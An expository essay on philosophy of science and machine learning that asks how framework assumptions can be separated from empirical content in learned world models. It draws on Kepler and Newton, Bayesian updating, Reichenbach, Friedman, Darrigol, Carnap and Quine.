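# Separating framework assumptions from empirical content in learned world models

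## What a learned world model is and what it might take for granted

A learned world model is a representation of how some part of the world works, which a learner builds from data. The learner may be a scientist, a child, a statistical procedure or a neural network (a mathematical function with many numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples). A physicist's theory of planetary motion is a learned world model, and so is a toddler's idea of where a ball goes when it rolls behind the sofa.

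Much of what such a model contains can be tested directly, for example by checking whether the ball comes out at the other side. But for any test, the learner needs a range of hypotheses to choose from and a way to tell which observations bear on them. A *framework assumption* is an assumption that helps determine either of these. The model's *empirical content* is whatever in it observation could support or count against, given those assumptions. It is far from obvious that every learned model can be divided this way, or that anyone examining the model could tell which parts are which.

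### One orbit, two readings

Suppose an astronomer has a list of a planet's positions relative to the sun, taken at equal time intervals. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations and interpreted such positions as points on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later interpreted the same kind of list as the path of a body that the sun's gravity continually pulls away from a straight line.

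The two readings call for different calculations. An ellipse with a known focus has three unknowns (its size, how elongated it is and which way it points), so three exact positions fix its shape. If the positions are noisy, every further one helps, and for the shape it makes no difference whether a position comes from last week or from ten years ago. To predict, the astronomer continues along the curve. On Newton's reading the starting point is an acceleration,

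$$\frac{d^2\vec r}{dt^2} = -GM\,\frac{\vec r}{|\vec r|^3},$$

where $\vec r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. Over a short interval $\Delta t$ this gives the next position from the last two:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\,\frac{\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^3}.$$

Suppose a body moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where $GM = 1$, and we read its position every 0.2 units of time. If the last two positions were (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next one. The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Older readings would add no information if the last two were exact.

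Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, similarly contrast a global fit to all past points with a local computation of force. They report that how much of the past a neural network received as input affected which of the two it came to resemble. The important quantities in Kepler's reading are the long and short axes of the ellipse, which no single moment reveals, while in Newton's they are distance, velocity and mass.

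Now suppose that one position lies slightly off the curve. An astronomer committed to the ellipse has to treat it as a bad measurement or give up the ellipse. An astronomer who computes forces could also explain it by an unseen body, perhaps a new planet, pulling on the known one. They interpret the position differently even though they predict the same orbit for a single small planet and a heavy sun.

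None of this puts the ellipse beyond the reach of evidence. Kepler got it from Brahe's data. But an astronomer who then uses it to sort good measurements from bad has given it a second job, and it is the second job that makes it a framework assumption. (Philosophers who speak of a "relativized a priori" have something like this in mind: principles that come before testing within a theory, though scientists may later replace them.)

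### States, and a rule for finding them

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states, $\Phi$, and a mapping $\phi$ that assigns each input to a state. This definition covers all the learners above. In chess-like games, the input could be the list of moves so far and the state the resulting board. Under Newtonian mechanics, the input is a stretch of the orbital record, and the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

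One of their test cases is simple enough to work through by hand. A walker stands on a line of numbered positions, starts at position 1, and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. With three positions and two steps there are five legal sequences:

| Sequence | State (final position) |
|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1 |
| right, left | 1 |
| stay, right | 2 |
| right, stay | 2 |
| right, right | 3 |

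Suppose a learner has to predict whether a lamp is on after each sequence. With no world model, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways the lamp could behave. If the lamp depends only on where the walker ends up, there are 2³ = 8, so this assumption rules out 24 possibilities before the learner has observed the lamp. The assumption also lets a learner who sees the lamp on after "stay, stay" conclude that it will be on after "right, left". Without it, the first observation has no bearing on the second case. Vafa and colleagues describe a world model in this sense, as a restriction on the possible functions from inputs to outputs. The lamp is also a simple example of how an assumption can determine which observations count as evidence about which cases.

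Machine learning researchers often expect a world model to include more than states. In their survey *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that "world model" means different things in different research communities, and they center their own account on the ability to predict the next state from the current state and an action. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual definition from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Under that definition, a world model has one rule for how states change, one for which observations each state produces, and one for rewards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is narrower in one respect, since it limits the term to compressed models of the physical world, which suits orbits better than board games.

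The state-and-mapping definition is a minimum, and a rule of change can be added to it. For Newtonian mechanics, leaving out the laws of motion would omit most of the theory, but the choice of states already includes part of it. Given the masses, a planet's position and velocity together determine where it goes next, but its position alone is not enough. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a state has to preserve the answers to the questions that matter but need not reproduce every observation.

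### A stricter definition for neural networks

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask for something more demanding. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room, a camera $\alpha$ turns the room into an image, and a network turns the image into motor commands by way of intermediate numbers, its activations $Z$. The activations contain a world model $M$, here the robot's place on a floor plan, if a simple function $g$ can read that place off the activations and the result agrees with a simple description of the room itself. Writing $f_1$ for the part of the network that computes the activations and $\varphi_1$ for the description, the condition is

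$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

for each state $w$ of the world, at least approximately.

The function $g$ must be simple because otherwise one could define $M$ as whatever $g$ returned, and every network would pass. Li and colleagues therefore fix the permitted functions in advance, for example to linear ones. They also add conditions to screen out uninteresting successes. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute $M$ directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it helps determine what the network does. Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and when the researchers fixed that unit at one value or the other, the network wrote positive or negative text.

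The two definitions match fairly well. $M$ corresponds to the state space $\Phi$, and the route from input through activations to $M$ corresponds to the mapping $\phi$. Neither definition covers the effects of actions. But Li and colleagues require the learner to represent the states internally, so a program that predicts tic-tac-toe perfectly from a giant lookup table has no model of the game by their definition. Vafa and colleagues specify the world model separately from any learner, then ask whether the learner extrapolates as though it used that model's states.

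The two definitions also differ in how they handle error. The stricter one requires the internal states to match a simple description of the world, so a badly mistaken model may not count as a model at all. That is reasonable for finding out whether a network has grasped something real. It is awkward for studying how a learner discovers that its basic assumptions were wrong, because the learner had a world model before the discovery as well as after it. The broader definition allows the earlier, mistaken model to count, but it gives no test for whether a particular learner has a particular world model, while the stricter one at least gives researchers somewhere to look.

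### Theories, children, statistics and networks

A scientific theory is the clearest example of a learned world model. *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) describes rival views of a theory as a set of sentences or a collection of mathematical models. On either view, something has to connect the theory to observation, and this connection supplies the mapping from inputs to states. One of the entry's examples identifies the temperature in a gas law with the reading on a reliable, properly calibrated thermometer. Anyone who uses this rule to test the gas law takes the thermometer's reliability for granted. Chu and colleagues likewise count Newton's laws as a world model in compact symbolic form.

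Children's intuitive theories are the expectations about objects, living things and other people that children form without formal teaching. The toddler watching the sofa represents a state (where the unseen ball is now) and has a way of working it out from what she saw a second ago. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a philosophical account meant to cover humans, machines, organisations and idealized reasoners. It uses the examples of a child who can tell unfamiliar dogs from unfamiliar cats and an athlete who can catch a ball. Neither needs to be able to state the regularities involved. Freeborn instead requires an internal model that has a stable connection to its target and from which the agent can derive predictions.

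In a statistical model, the states are usually hidden variables. A doctor's model of an infection might have two states, infected and not infected, and take test results as inputs. The mapping returns a probability for each state, so the definition has to allow for probabilities. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks. They treat the data as coming from hidden variables, and learning a world model as recovering those variables, up to some simple transformation.

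So all four kinds of learner qualify, but only in a weak sense. A physicist can write down the inverse-square law, examine it and cross it out, but a child can't do that with her ideas about balls. Whatever a network has learned is stored in the values of a great many unlabelled parameters.

### Bayes' rule and what it leaves alone

The clearest vocabulary for what a learner assumes comes from Bayesian probability theory, which treats learning as a change in the probabilities of hypotheses. The *hypothesis space* is the set of hypotheses the learner can entertain. The *prior*, $P(h)$, is the probability of a hypothesis $h$ before new data $d$ arrive. The *likelihood*, $P(d \mid h)$, is the probability of those data if $h$ is true, and the *posterior*, $P(h \mid d)$, is the probability of $h$ once the learner has taken the data into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

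$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis in the space.

Imagine an astronomer who considers only two shapes for an orbit, a circle centred on the sun and a markedly elongated ellipse, and gives them prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Two sightings then put the planet at clearly different distances from the sun. If the orbit is a circle, only instrument error could produce that result, and she puts its probability at 0.05. If the orbit is an ellipse she puts it at 0.6. The posterior probability of the ellipse is

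$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.16} = 0.75.$$

A second, independent pair of sightings with the same result would raise it to about 0.97. Her initial preference for circles was an assumption, but a few observations overturned it.

Her other assumptions did not change. If she had trusted her instrument less and put the chance of such an error at 0.3, the first pair of sightings would have raised the probability of the ellipse only from 0.2 to about 0.33. At 0.6, the sightings would have been no evidence either way. And if the planet is in fact spiralling slowly into the sun, she cannot learn this from any number of sightings, because the spiral is not in her hypothesis space and Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses that are. In this calculation, then, framework assumptions are most likely to be found in the hypothesis space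 and the likelihoods. But the line between framework and empirical content is not fixed, because she could also treat the instrument's error rate as unknown, give it a prior and update it on the data.

*Inductive bias* is a more general term that also applies to learners that never calculate a posterior. It is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. Given that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, one learner may double the next input and answer 6 for 3, while another continues the powers of two and answers 8. Both rules fit the data equally well. In a Bayesian learner, the bias is explicit in the hypothesis space, the prior and the likelihoods. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture, the format of the data and the training procedure, and often nobody chose it deliberately. Zhang and colleagues argue that, because different internal solutions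 can fit the same data equally well, a network may need an inductive bias, such as the one towards simple functions that they study, to arrive at the right hidden variables.

A network's inductive bias may not be the same as its framework assumptions. The assumption that only the walker's position matters would show up as a bias in predictions about the lamp. But a network might favour smooth curves only because its training procedure reaches them first, even if nothing in the network functions as an assumption when it later uses evidence. A bias is a pattern in what a learner does with data, and further argument is needed to show what the learner presupposes.

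### Three questions

The first question about any learned world model is whether it contains framework assumptions. Perhaps the astronomer's ellipse differs from an ordinary measurement only in degree, in that she is slower to give it up.

If there are such assumptions, we may not be able to identify them. The two readings of the orbit predict the same positions for a lone planet, so successful predictions would not show which reading the astronomer was using. We can at least ask a person, although people are not always right about what they assume.

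The third is how a learner can revise such assumptions when data conflict with them. Unlike an ordinary claim, a framework assumption helps determine which observations count as evidence for or against it. For example, an astronomer who assumes that an orbit is a certain ellipse, and discards every sighting that falls off it, discards the observations that could have shown her the ellipse was wrong.

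## What makes an assumption functionally prior

As with Kepler's ellipse, where an assumption comes from is separate from how people use it. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose work most of this discussion descends from, did not separate the two. He held that some knowledge is *a priori*, meaning that it does not rest on experience, and that nobody could experience objects without it. Euclid's geometry, the geometry of flat space, was one of his main examples. When Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity used a different geometry for physical space, philosophers had to decide how much of Kant's view to keep.

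### Reichenbach's two meanings of "a priori"

Reichenbach (1965), in *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge*, first published in German in 1920, found two meanings in Kant's term "a priori". An a priori principle is supposed to be "true for all times" and also "constituting the concept of object", which means that without it a person would have sensations but nothing definite for them to be about. Reichenbach dropped the permanence and kept the constitutive role. De Boer (2010), in *Kant, Reichenbach, and the Fate of A Priori Principles*, reads this as an attempt to transform Kant's philosophy rather than oppose it.

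The constitutive role is easiest to see in a measurement. Suppose a physicist testing Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, looks at a pressure gauge. She sees the pointer and the factory label on the dial. Two views of the gauge that differ only in the label count as the same reading, so she must already have separated the relevant part of what she sees from the rest, and she needs some physics to do that. Reichenbach called matching equations to things *coordination*. It differs from pairing the members of two mathematical sets because only the equations are defined beforehand, whereas in mathematics both sets are. He argued that coordination partly settles what the physical quantities are.

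Physicists still can't match them however they like, because different routes to the same quantity have to give the same number. Einstein's theory predicts that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers also need theories about their instruments to get a number from a photograph, so if photographs gave 10 arcseconds, two chains of reasoning would contradict each other. When all such chains agree, Reichenbach calls the coordination unique.

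He then divides the principles of physics into two classes. *Axioms of coordination* are general rules that make a unique coordination possible. In classical physics they include Euclid's geometry, the rule that forces add as vectors, and the principle that a particle remains the same thing over time. *Axioms of connection* are fundamental laws that relate particular quantities, such as Einstein's equations of gravitation. These axioms presuppose that the quantities have meaning.

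A rule about measurement error is also an axiom of coordination. If five weighings of a stone give slightly different results, someone has to decide whether the stone's weight changed, and that depends on how much scatter they expect from error alone. The error rate that the astronomer assigned to her instrument served the same purpose in the Bayesian example. Padovani argues that Reichenbach first developed the idea of coordination in his work on probability, and that the idea was more sophisticated than commentators usually suggest.

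### How a presupposition can fail

Kant argued that no experience could refute a constitutive principle, because every experience presupposes such principles. Anyone who interprets data must therefore reject from the outset any interpretation that conflicts with them.

Reichenbach's reply starts with an ordinary law. A physicist who insists that the pressure of a gas times the *square* of its volume is constant can always protect this formula by blaming disturbances in the apparatus, leaving out the worst readings and bending the curve between the points she has measured. But she then abandons what Reichenbach calls normal induction, the practice of drawing an average curve through scattered points and extending it smoothly. Without it, she has no fixed standard for when two measurements agree, and so no unique coordination. He argues that protecting an axiom of coordination in this way has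 the same result. For example, the energy of an electron rises ever more steeply as its speed approaches that of light. To keep Newton's absolute time, a physicist would have to suppose that the curve has a sudden kink somewhere above the highest speed anyone has measured.

This shows that a set of principles can conflict with experience, but not which principle to give up. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré worked out a version of special relativity that agreed with Einstein's on every observation but kept absolute time. The philosopher Moritz Schlick argued to Reichenbach that his constitutive principles were no different from conventions, and Reichenbach soon adopted a form of conventionalism.

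Reichenbach argues that people can collect evidence for new principles even if every measuring instrument relies on the old ones, because the old principles can hold approximately in simple cases. Loránd Eötvös used Euclid's geometry to interpret what happened inside his torsion balance, a delicate instrument for comparing forces, but his result supported a theory in which Euclid's geometry fails over astronomical distances. Similarly, an astronomer can ignore Einstein's correction for moving clocks when she carries her watch from one table to another, and still use the watch to time an observation of Mercury that supports Einstein's theory.

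A principle can also change its class. In general relativity, the geometry of space depends on the matter in it, so the rules for calculating lengths have become part of what the theory describes. Reichenbach concludes that these rules have changed from an axiom of coordination to an axiom of connection. On his revised view, a principle is a priori because of its logical function in a body of knowledge, regardless of how people discovered it or how long it will last.

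### From stipulation to function

C. I. Lewis argued in "A Pragmatic Conception of the A Priori" (1923) that a priori truths are definitions and criteria that people lay down to classify experience. Observation can show that a definition is useless, in which case people may replace it, but it cannot show that the definition is false.

One of Lewis's examples comes from Einstein. Lightning strikes a railway line in two distant places, and someone asks whether the strikes were simultaneous. Einstein proposed to call them simultaneous if an observer halfway between them sees both flashes together. This assumes that light takes the same time to travel each half of the distance, which Einstein presented as a stipulation, not a hypothesis about light. Lewis argues that until someone adopts such a criterion, the question has no definite answer for experiment to find.

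Arthur Pap argued in *The A Priori in Physical Theory* (1946) that a statement can begin as a generalization from experiments and later become a rule. He called a statement used as a rule functionally a priori. Suppose chemists find that a pure substance always melts at 44 °C. If they later conclude that any sample melting at 50 °C must be impure, they are using the same statement as a test of purity. Its wording hasn't changed, so one has to look at how the chemists use it to determine its status.

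### Friedman's three levels

Giovanelli's *Zwei Bedeutungen des Apriori* recounts that Michael Friedman brought Reichenbach's distinction back into the philosophy of science at the end of the 1990s. Friedman's *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) sets out three levels. He was arguing against W. V. Quine's holism, which denies any principled division between a theory's framework and its factual claims.

| Level | Newtonian mechanics | General relativity |
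|---|---|---|
| Philosophical frameworks that guide the change from one theory to another | Debates in natural philosophy about space, matter and motion | Debates about geometry and motion, including work by Helmholtz, Mach and Poincaré |
| Constitutive principles | Euclid's geometry, calculus, the three laws of motion | Curved geometry, the light principle applied locally, the equivalence principle |
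| Empirical laws | The law of gravitation | Einstein's field equations |

Friedman (2009) argues in *Einstein, Kant, and the relativized a priori* that Einstein's creation of both theories of relativity is an instance of what Reichenbach had in mind. In *A Fourfold Classification of Scientific Principles*, Fasol divides constitutive principles into two sorts. Calculus and geometry let physicists formulate empirical laws, and physical principles such as the laws of motion connect the mathematics with what physicists observe.

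The Newtonian case is simple enough to calculate. The law of gravitation gives the force on a planet of mass $m$, and the second law of motion gives the effect of a force:

$$\vec F = -GMm\,\frac{\vec r}{|\vec r|^3}, \qquad \vec F = m\,\frac{d^2\vec r}{dt^2}.$$

The law of gravitation and Newton's second law together yield the formula for acceleration that the astronomer used to predict an orbit. The law of gravitation by itself contains nothing about motion. Suppose a force produced a velocity instead of an acceleration, so that $\vec F = m\,d\vec r/dt$ in suitable units. With $GM = 1$, a planet starting at distance 1 would then move straight towards the sun and hit it after a third of a unit of time. In Newton's mechanics, it could circle the sun once every 6.3 units. Observing that orbit would support the law of gravitation under Newton's mechanics but refute it under the alternative.

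In general relativity, the field equations relate the curvature of space-time to matter and energy. To derive a planet's path from that curvature, physicists need a further principle about how bodies move. Friedman's version of the equivalence principle says that freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths the curved geometry allows. He therefore counts this principle as constitutive and the field equations as empirical.

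Landsman, in *Philosophy of Mathematical Physics*, defends a similar view, in which physical theories fix the meanings of terms and scientists use particular models of a theory to compare it with data. For example, a theory may define what makes a system deterministic, while only some of its models are deterministic.

### What functional priority is not

Reichenbach, Lewis, Pap and Friedman disagree about much, but they all identify assumptions by the role those assumptions play in testing other claims. *Functionally prior* refers to this role, which is easy to confuse with several other properties.

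Functionally prior assumptions can be learned rather than innate. For example, physicists came to believe partly through experiment that light has the same speed for every observer, and Einstein then used that assumption to define time at distant places.

An assumption can be functionally prior without being analytic, that is, true by virtue of its meaning, like "all triangles have three sides". General relativity presupposes that a body's resistance to acceleration is proportional to the pull of gravity on it. Someone could understand this and still deny it, which is why Eötvös had reason to test it by measurement.

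A functionally prior assumption can even be very improbable. An astronomer might photograph stars near the eclipsed sun to find out whether gravity bends light. When she works out their positions, she assumes that light travels in straight lines inside her telescope. If Einstein is right, this is very slightly false. She may think it is almost certainly not exactly true, but every position she measures relies on it. Certainty also doesn't make an assumption functionally prior, since she may be certain that she wore a coat to the observatory, but no claim about the stars depends on that.

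The last property, *entrenchment*, is a reasoner's reluctance to give up a claim. A laboratory technician might check a balance against a standard weight every Monday and correct the week's readings accordingly. Every result that week presupposes Monday's correction, but she will readily replace the correction if the standard weight gives a different reading on Friday.

### Wittgenstein's hinges

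In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that people can doubt and investigate some things only because they do not question others, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. A historian may check a story about Napoleon against the documents, but she does not check whether every document about Napoleon is a forgery. If she took that possibility seriously, she would have nothing to check the story against.

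Many of Wittgenstein's examples are ordinary facts that look nothing like an axiom of coordination, such as that the Earth existed long before he was born, that he had two hands and that he had never been on the moon. Some depend on who is speaking and when, since a few people have now been to the moon. Wittgenstein also compared such propositions to the bed of a river, which channels the water but can shift over time. This is close to Pap's view of hardened generalizations, except that nobody need have tested a hinge, or even stated it.

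The hinges make it harder to say what is special about geometry or the laws of motion. If an ordinary fact can also stand fast while people investigate other things, standing fast is not enough to make a principle constitutive.

### The missing parallax

One proposal is that an assumption $A$ is functionally prior if changing it changes what the data support. In Bayesian terms, the support that data $d$ give to a hypothesis $h$ depends on the ratio

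$$\frac{P(d \mid h, A)}{P(d \mid \text{not-}h, A)},$$

and $A$ passes the test if replacing it with something else alters this ratio. The second law of motion passes, as the planet falling into the sun shows. Unfortunately, so do many claims that nobody would call constitutive.

The classic case is stellar parallax. If the Earth goes round the sun, a nearby star should appear to shift over six months, just as a nearby tree shifts against distant hills when one walks past it. Brahe could measure positions to about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) and found no shift. For a star at $D$ times the Earth's distance from the sun, the full shift is about $2/D$ radians, which is less than one arcminute if $D$ is greater than about 6,900. For Saturn, the farthest planet then known, $D$ is about 10. Anyone who believed the Earth moved therefore had to put the stars roughly 700 times as far away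 as Saturn, and Brahe found so much empty space unbelievable.

Suppose an astronomer thinks it equally likely that the Earth moves and that it doesn't. She also assumes that the stars are near, so that the chance of finding no shift in their apparent positions would be 0.05 if the Earth moved and 1 if it stood still. After finding no shift, she should give the Earth's motion a probability of 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. If she instead assumes that the stars are extremely far away, the chance is 1 either way and the probability stays at 0.5. Changing her assumption about the stars turns the same observation from strong evidence against the Earth's motion into no evidence. But the distance of the stars is an ordinary factual matter, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel published a measurement of one star's distance, based on a parallax of about a third of an arcsecond.

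One way to judge whether an assumption is functionally prior to a claim is to see how many tests of the claim depend on it. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered that stars trace small yearly loops because the Earth's velocity changes the direction from which their light seems to come. This effect, called aberration, is the same size for near and distant stars, so astronomers could test the Earth's motion without knowing how far away the stars were. It is much harder to test the law of gravitation without any principle about what forces do. A physicist could avoid measuring accelerations by using a spring balance, but she would still have to assume that the forces on a body at rest cancel out.

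As a working definition, an assumption is functionally prior to a claim, within a model, if every test of the claim that the model makes available relies on the assumption. The assumption may have any origin, and people may later revise it. Priority depends on the model and the available tests, so an assumption can lose its priority when someone invents a new test, as Bradley did for the Earth's motion.

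Some hinges satisfy this definition too. All evidence about Napoleon presupposes that the Earth is more than a few decades old. If that were false, the stories about Napoleon would also be false, but we would still understand them. By contrast, if physicists dropped the laws of motion without replacing them, the law of gravitation would have no definite consequences for how planets move, though it would not become false. So a *constitutive principle* has to meet a further condition: without it or a substitute, other claims in the theory would have no definite empirical meaning.

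The claim that the Earth moves also gives no definite prediction about parallax without some view about the distance of the stars. But the astronomer's model already treats distance as a quantity that might have various values, so she can average over them. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the stars are near and a 10% chance that they are very far away, then the chance of seeing no shift from a moving Earth is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. Seeing no shift then lowers the probability that the Earth moves from 0.5 to about 0.13. A physicist with no assumption about what forces do has no range of alternatives to average over in the same way.

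If a physicist measures force independently, by how far it stretches a spring, she can propose that force is proportional to some power of acceleration and let experiments determine the power. Newton's second law is then one hypothesis among many, and her assumptions about the spring are constitutive instead. Whether a principle is constitutive depends on what else in the model gives the principle's terms their meaning.

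### Darrigol's alternative

Olivier Darrigol, a historian of physics, makes the same objection to Friedman. Daniel Bernoulli and some later textbook writers treated the second law of motion as an empirical discovery, and Darrigol finds nothing in Friedman's account that shows they were wrong. In general relativity, physicists can derive both the field equations and the rule for falling bodies from a more general principle together with some assumptions about symmetry and simplicity, so it seems arbitrary to call one constitutive and the other empirical. Darrigol accepts that a theory's claims form layers, since the law of gravitation depends on the laws of motion in a way that they do not depend on it. But he objects that Friedman cannot say exactly where to draw the line between constitutive and empirical claims.

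Darrigol also objects that Reichenbach and Friedman find constitutive principles by working out what a finished theory presupposes, so their method can't identify the principles of a theory that nobody has yet formulated. He proposes starting instead from conditions under which a part of nature would be comprehensible at all. These include demands that certain quantities be measurable, that causes have regular effects, and that a new theory agree with older ones where those succeeded.

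Darrigol's clearest example goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. If people measure distances with rigid rods, two rods that match when laid side by side must also match whenever they meet again, wherever they have been in the meantime. People can check this before they have any theory of geometry. Darrigol argues that if space is also smooth and rigid bodies can move freely without changing shape, then in a small right-angled triangle the ratio of a short side to the longest side depends only on the angle between them.

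Now take a small triangle with its right angle at $O$ and longest side $AB$, and draw a line from $O$ that meets $AB$ at a right angle at $H$. The triangles $OAB$ and $HAO$ share the angle at $A$, and $OAB$ and $HBO$ share the angle at $B$. Therefore

$$\frac{AH}{OA} = \frac{OA}{AB}, \qquad \frac{BH}{OB} = \frac{OB}{AB}.$$

Since $AB = AH + BH$, it follows that

$$AB^2 = OA^2 + OB^2,$$

which is Pythagoras' theorem. So space must be Euclidean on a small scale if people can measure it with rods in this way, although it may be curved on a large one. Darrigol gives a similar derivation of the basic law of levers and pulleys, in which the main premise is that perpetual motion is impossible.

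The condition on rods is easier to recognize in advance than an axiom of geometry. But it can fail, as it does in general relativity, where there are no large rigid bodies. Darrigol also grants that people arrived at such conditions through long empirical work, and the theories he derives from them were already known to physicists. He can point to Einstein, for whom questions about measuring space and time mattered before the theory existed. Still, finding simple premises for a known theory is different from picking the right premises when the theory is unknown.

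### Fasol's four kinds of principle

Fasol instead criticizes Friedman for applying one label to things as unlike as calculus and the equivalence principle, and proposes combining two distinctions. The first separates principles that belong to a particular theory from conditions of doing science at all, which survive changes of theory. The second separates principles that prescribe how nature must behave from those that only make a description possible. Taking the Big Bang as time zero is an example of the latter, because it gives meaning to "the age of the universe" without requiring that the universe began then.

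| | Prescribes how nature must behave | Makes a description possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of any one theory** | Constitutive in Kant's sense: nature obeys mathematical laws, the future resembles the past | Methodological: simplicity, systematic unity |
| **Belongs to a particular theory** | Ontological: fields, space-time structures, kinds of particle | Physical: Newton's laws of motion, the light principle |

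Fasol would reserve "constitutive" for the top left-hand cell, but allows that the others are constitutive in a looser sense. Even principles in that cell can fail. The principle that a particle remains the same thing over time prescribes how nature must behave, and quantum physics undermined it.

The classification does show a difference that Friedman's label hides. Physicists use Euclidean geometry to describe bodies in classical mechanics, whereas the structure of space-time is itself one of the things that general relativity posits. Geometry has therefore moved from the bottom right cell of Fasol's scheme to the bottom left, much as Reichenbach held that it had changed from an axiom of coordination to an axiom of connection.

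Other cases are harder to place. Fasol puts Newton's laws of motion among the principles that only make a description possible, but the law of inertia also makes a claim about nature by implying that there is a frame of reference in which all bodies free of forces move in straight lines. The table also has no place for ordinary auxiliary assumptions, such as the distance of the stars, so anyone who uses it must already have set them aside. It doesn't answer Darrigol's objection about timing either, because one must know the principles of a theory before sorting them into four kinds.

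## Carnap's division of framework from fact and Quine's objection

Darrigol objected that Friedman could not say where the constitutive part of a theory stops. Rudolf Carnap, a leading philosopher of the Vienna Circle, had tried to draw that boundary using the rules of a language. Quine replied that no such boundary exists, and Friedman developed his own view partly in answer to Quine.

### Questions inside and outside a framework

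In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) says that people who want to talk about a new kind of thing, such as numbers or points of space-time, need new expressions and rules for using them. He calls such a system a *linguistic framework*. An *internal question* arises within a framework. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is internal to the framework of everyday things, and people answer it by looking. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to the framework of numbers, and people answer it by calculating (101 is prime). An *external question* concerns the framework as a whole, as when a philosopher asks whether material things or numbers really exist.

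Carnap argues that external questions, as philosophers usually mean them, have no true or false answers. To find out whether King Arthur was real, historians try to fit him into a time and place alongside other real people and events. No one can do this for the whole system of things, because there is nothing further to fit it into. Carnap concludes that unless the two sides of such a dispute can agree on what would count as evidence, their question is the practical one of whether to talk in terms of things at all. Its answer can be more or less useful, but not true or false.

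On this account, accepting a framework includes accepting rules for testing statements, so Carnap's frameworks contain framework assumptions in the sense used here. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Eklund's alternative reading, on which a framework is just a natural language, such as English. That would make frameworks much less relevant to evidence, since two English speakers can disagree completely about which evidence supports which claims.

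Experience can still influence the choice of a framework. Physicists give the position of an event with three real numbers, although every measurement yields a fraction. They could use only fractions without contradicting any experiment, but then no number would give the length of a unit square's diagonal, √2, and geometry would become very awkward. The choice of three numbers rather than four depends more on observation. Carnap imagines that investigators confirm, beyond reasonable doubt, reports from séances that a ball has passed out of a sealed box. Physicists might then do well to add a fourth dimension of space.

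Carnap insists that the ball would make the new framework advisable but would not be evidence that it is true. Yet an astronomer who accepts that a new planet exists because it simplifies her account of the other orbits also seems to do something advisable, and everyone agrees that the planet's existence is a matter of fact. To treat the two cases differently, Carnap needs a principled difference between adopting a rule of language and adopting a belief. He relies on the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by virtue of their meaning, and all others.

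### Quine's argument

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, first argues that the usual way of explaining "analytic" is circular. On this account, "all bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. One might define synonyms as expressions that people can swap without turning a truth into a falsehood. But if every creature with a heart also has a kidney, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test in a language rich enough for most of science, even though they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would separate them, since creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But "necessarily" here means roughly "it is analytic that", so this definition of synonymy already relies on the notion of analyticity.

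Carnap preferred artificial languages with explicit rules. Quine objected that listing sentences under the heading "Semantical Rules" shows which ones somebody picked out, but not how they differ from other truths.

Putnam (2010), in *'Two dogmas' revisited*, thinks it much too simple to read the paper as nothing more than a complaint about circular definitions. Its second half contains an argument about evidence, which goes roughly as follows:

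1. The truth of a statement depends on both language and the world. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if Brutus had stayed at home, and also if "killed" meant "begat".
2. To divide the truth of a single statement into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact, one would have to say which experiences count for or against that statement taken by itself. An analytic statement would be the extreme case, which experience confirms whatever happens.
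3. But statements about the world face experience only together.
4. When experience conflicts with a whole body of statements, people can therefore keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. Equally, they may revise any of them.
5. So no principled line separates statements that hold by convention from statements that hold because of the facts. There is only a difference in how readily people revise them.

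Quine takes the third step from Carnap's early work. In 1928 Carnap had tried to reduce talk of physical objects to talk of experience. He planned to assign qualities, such as colours, to points of space and time so that the resulting world would be as simple and uneventful as experience allowed. Whether a particular point is red then depends on what makes the whole assignment simplest, so "this point is red" cannot be matched with its own set of experiences. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued that scientists cannot tell from a failed prediction alone which premise is wrong.

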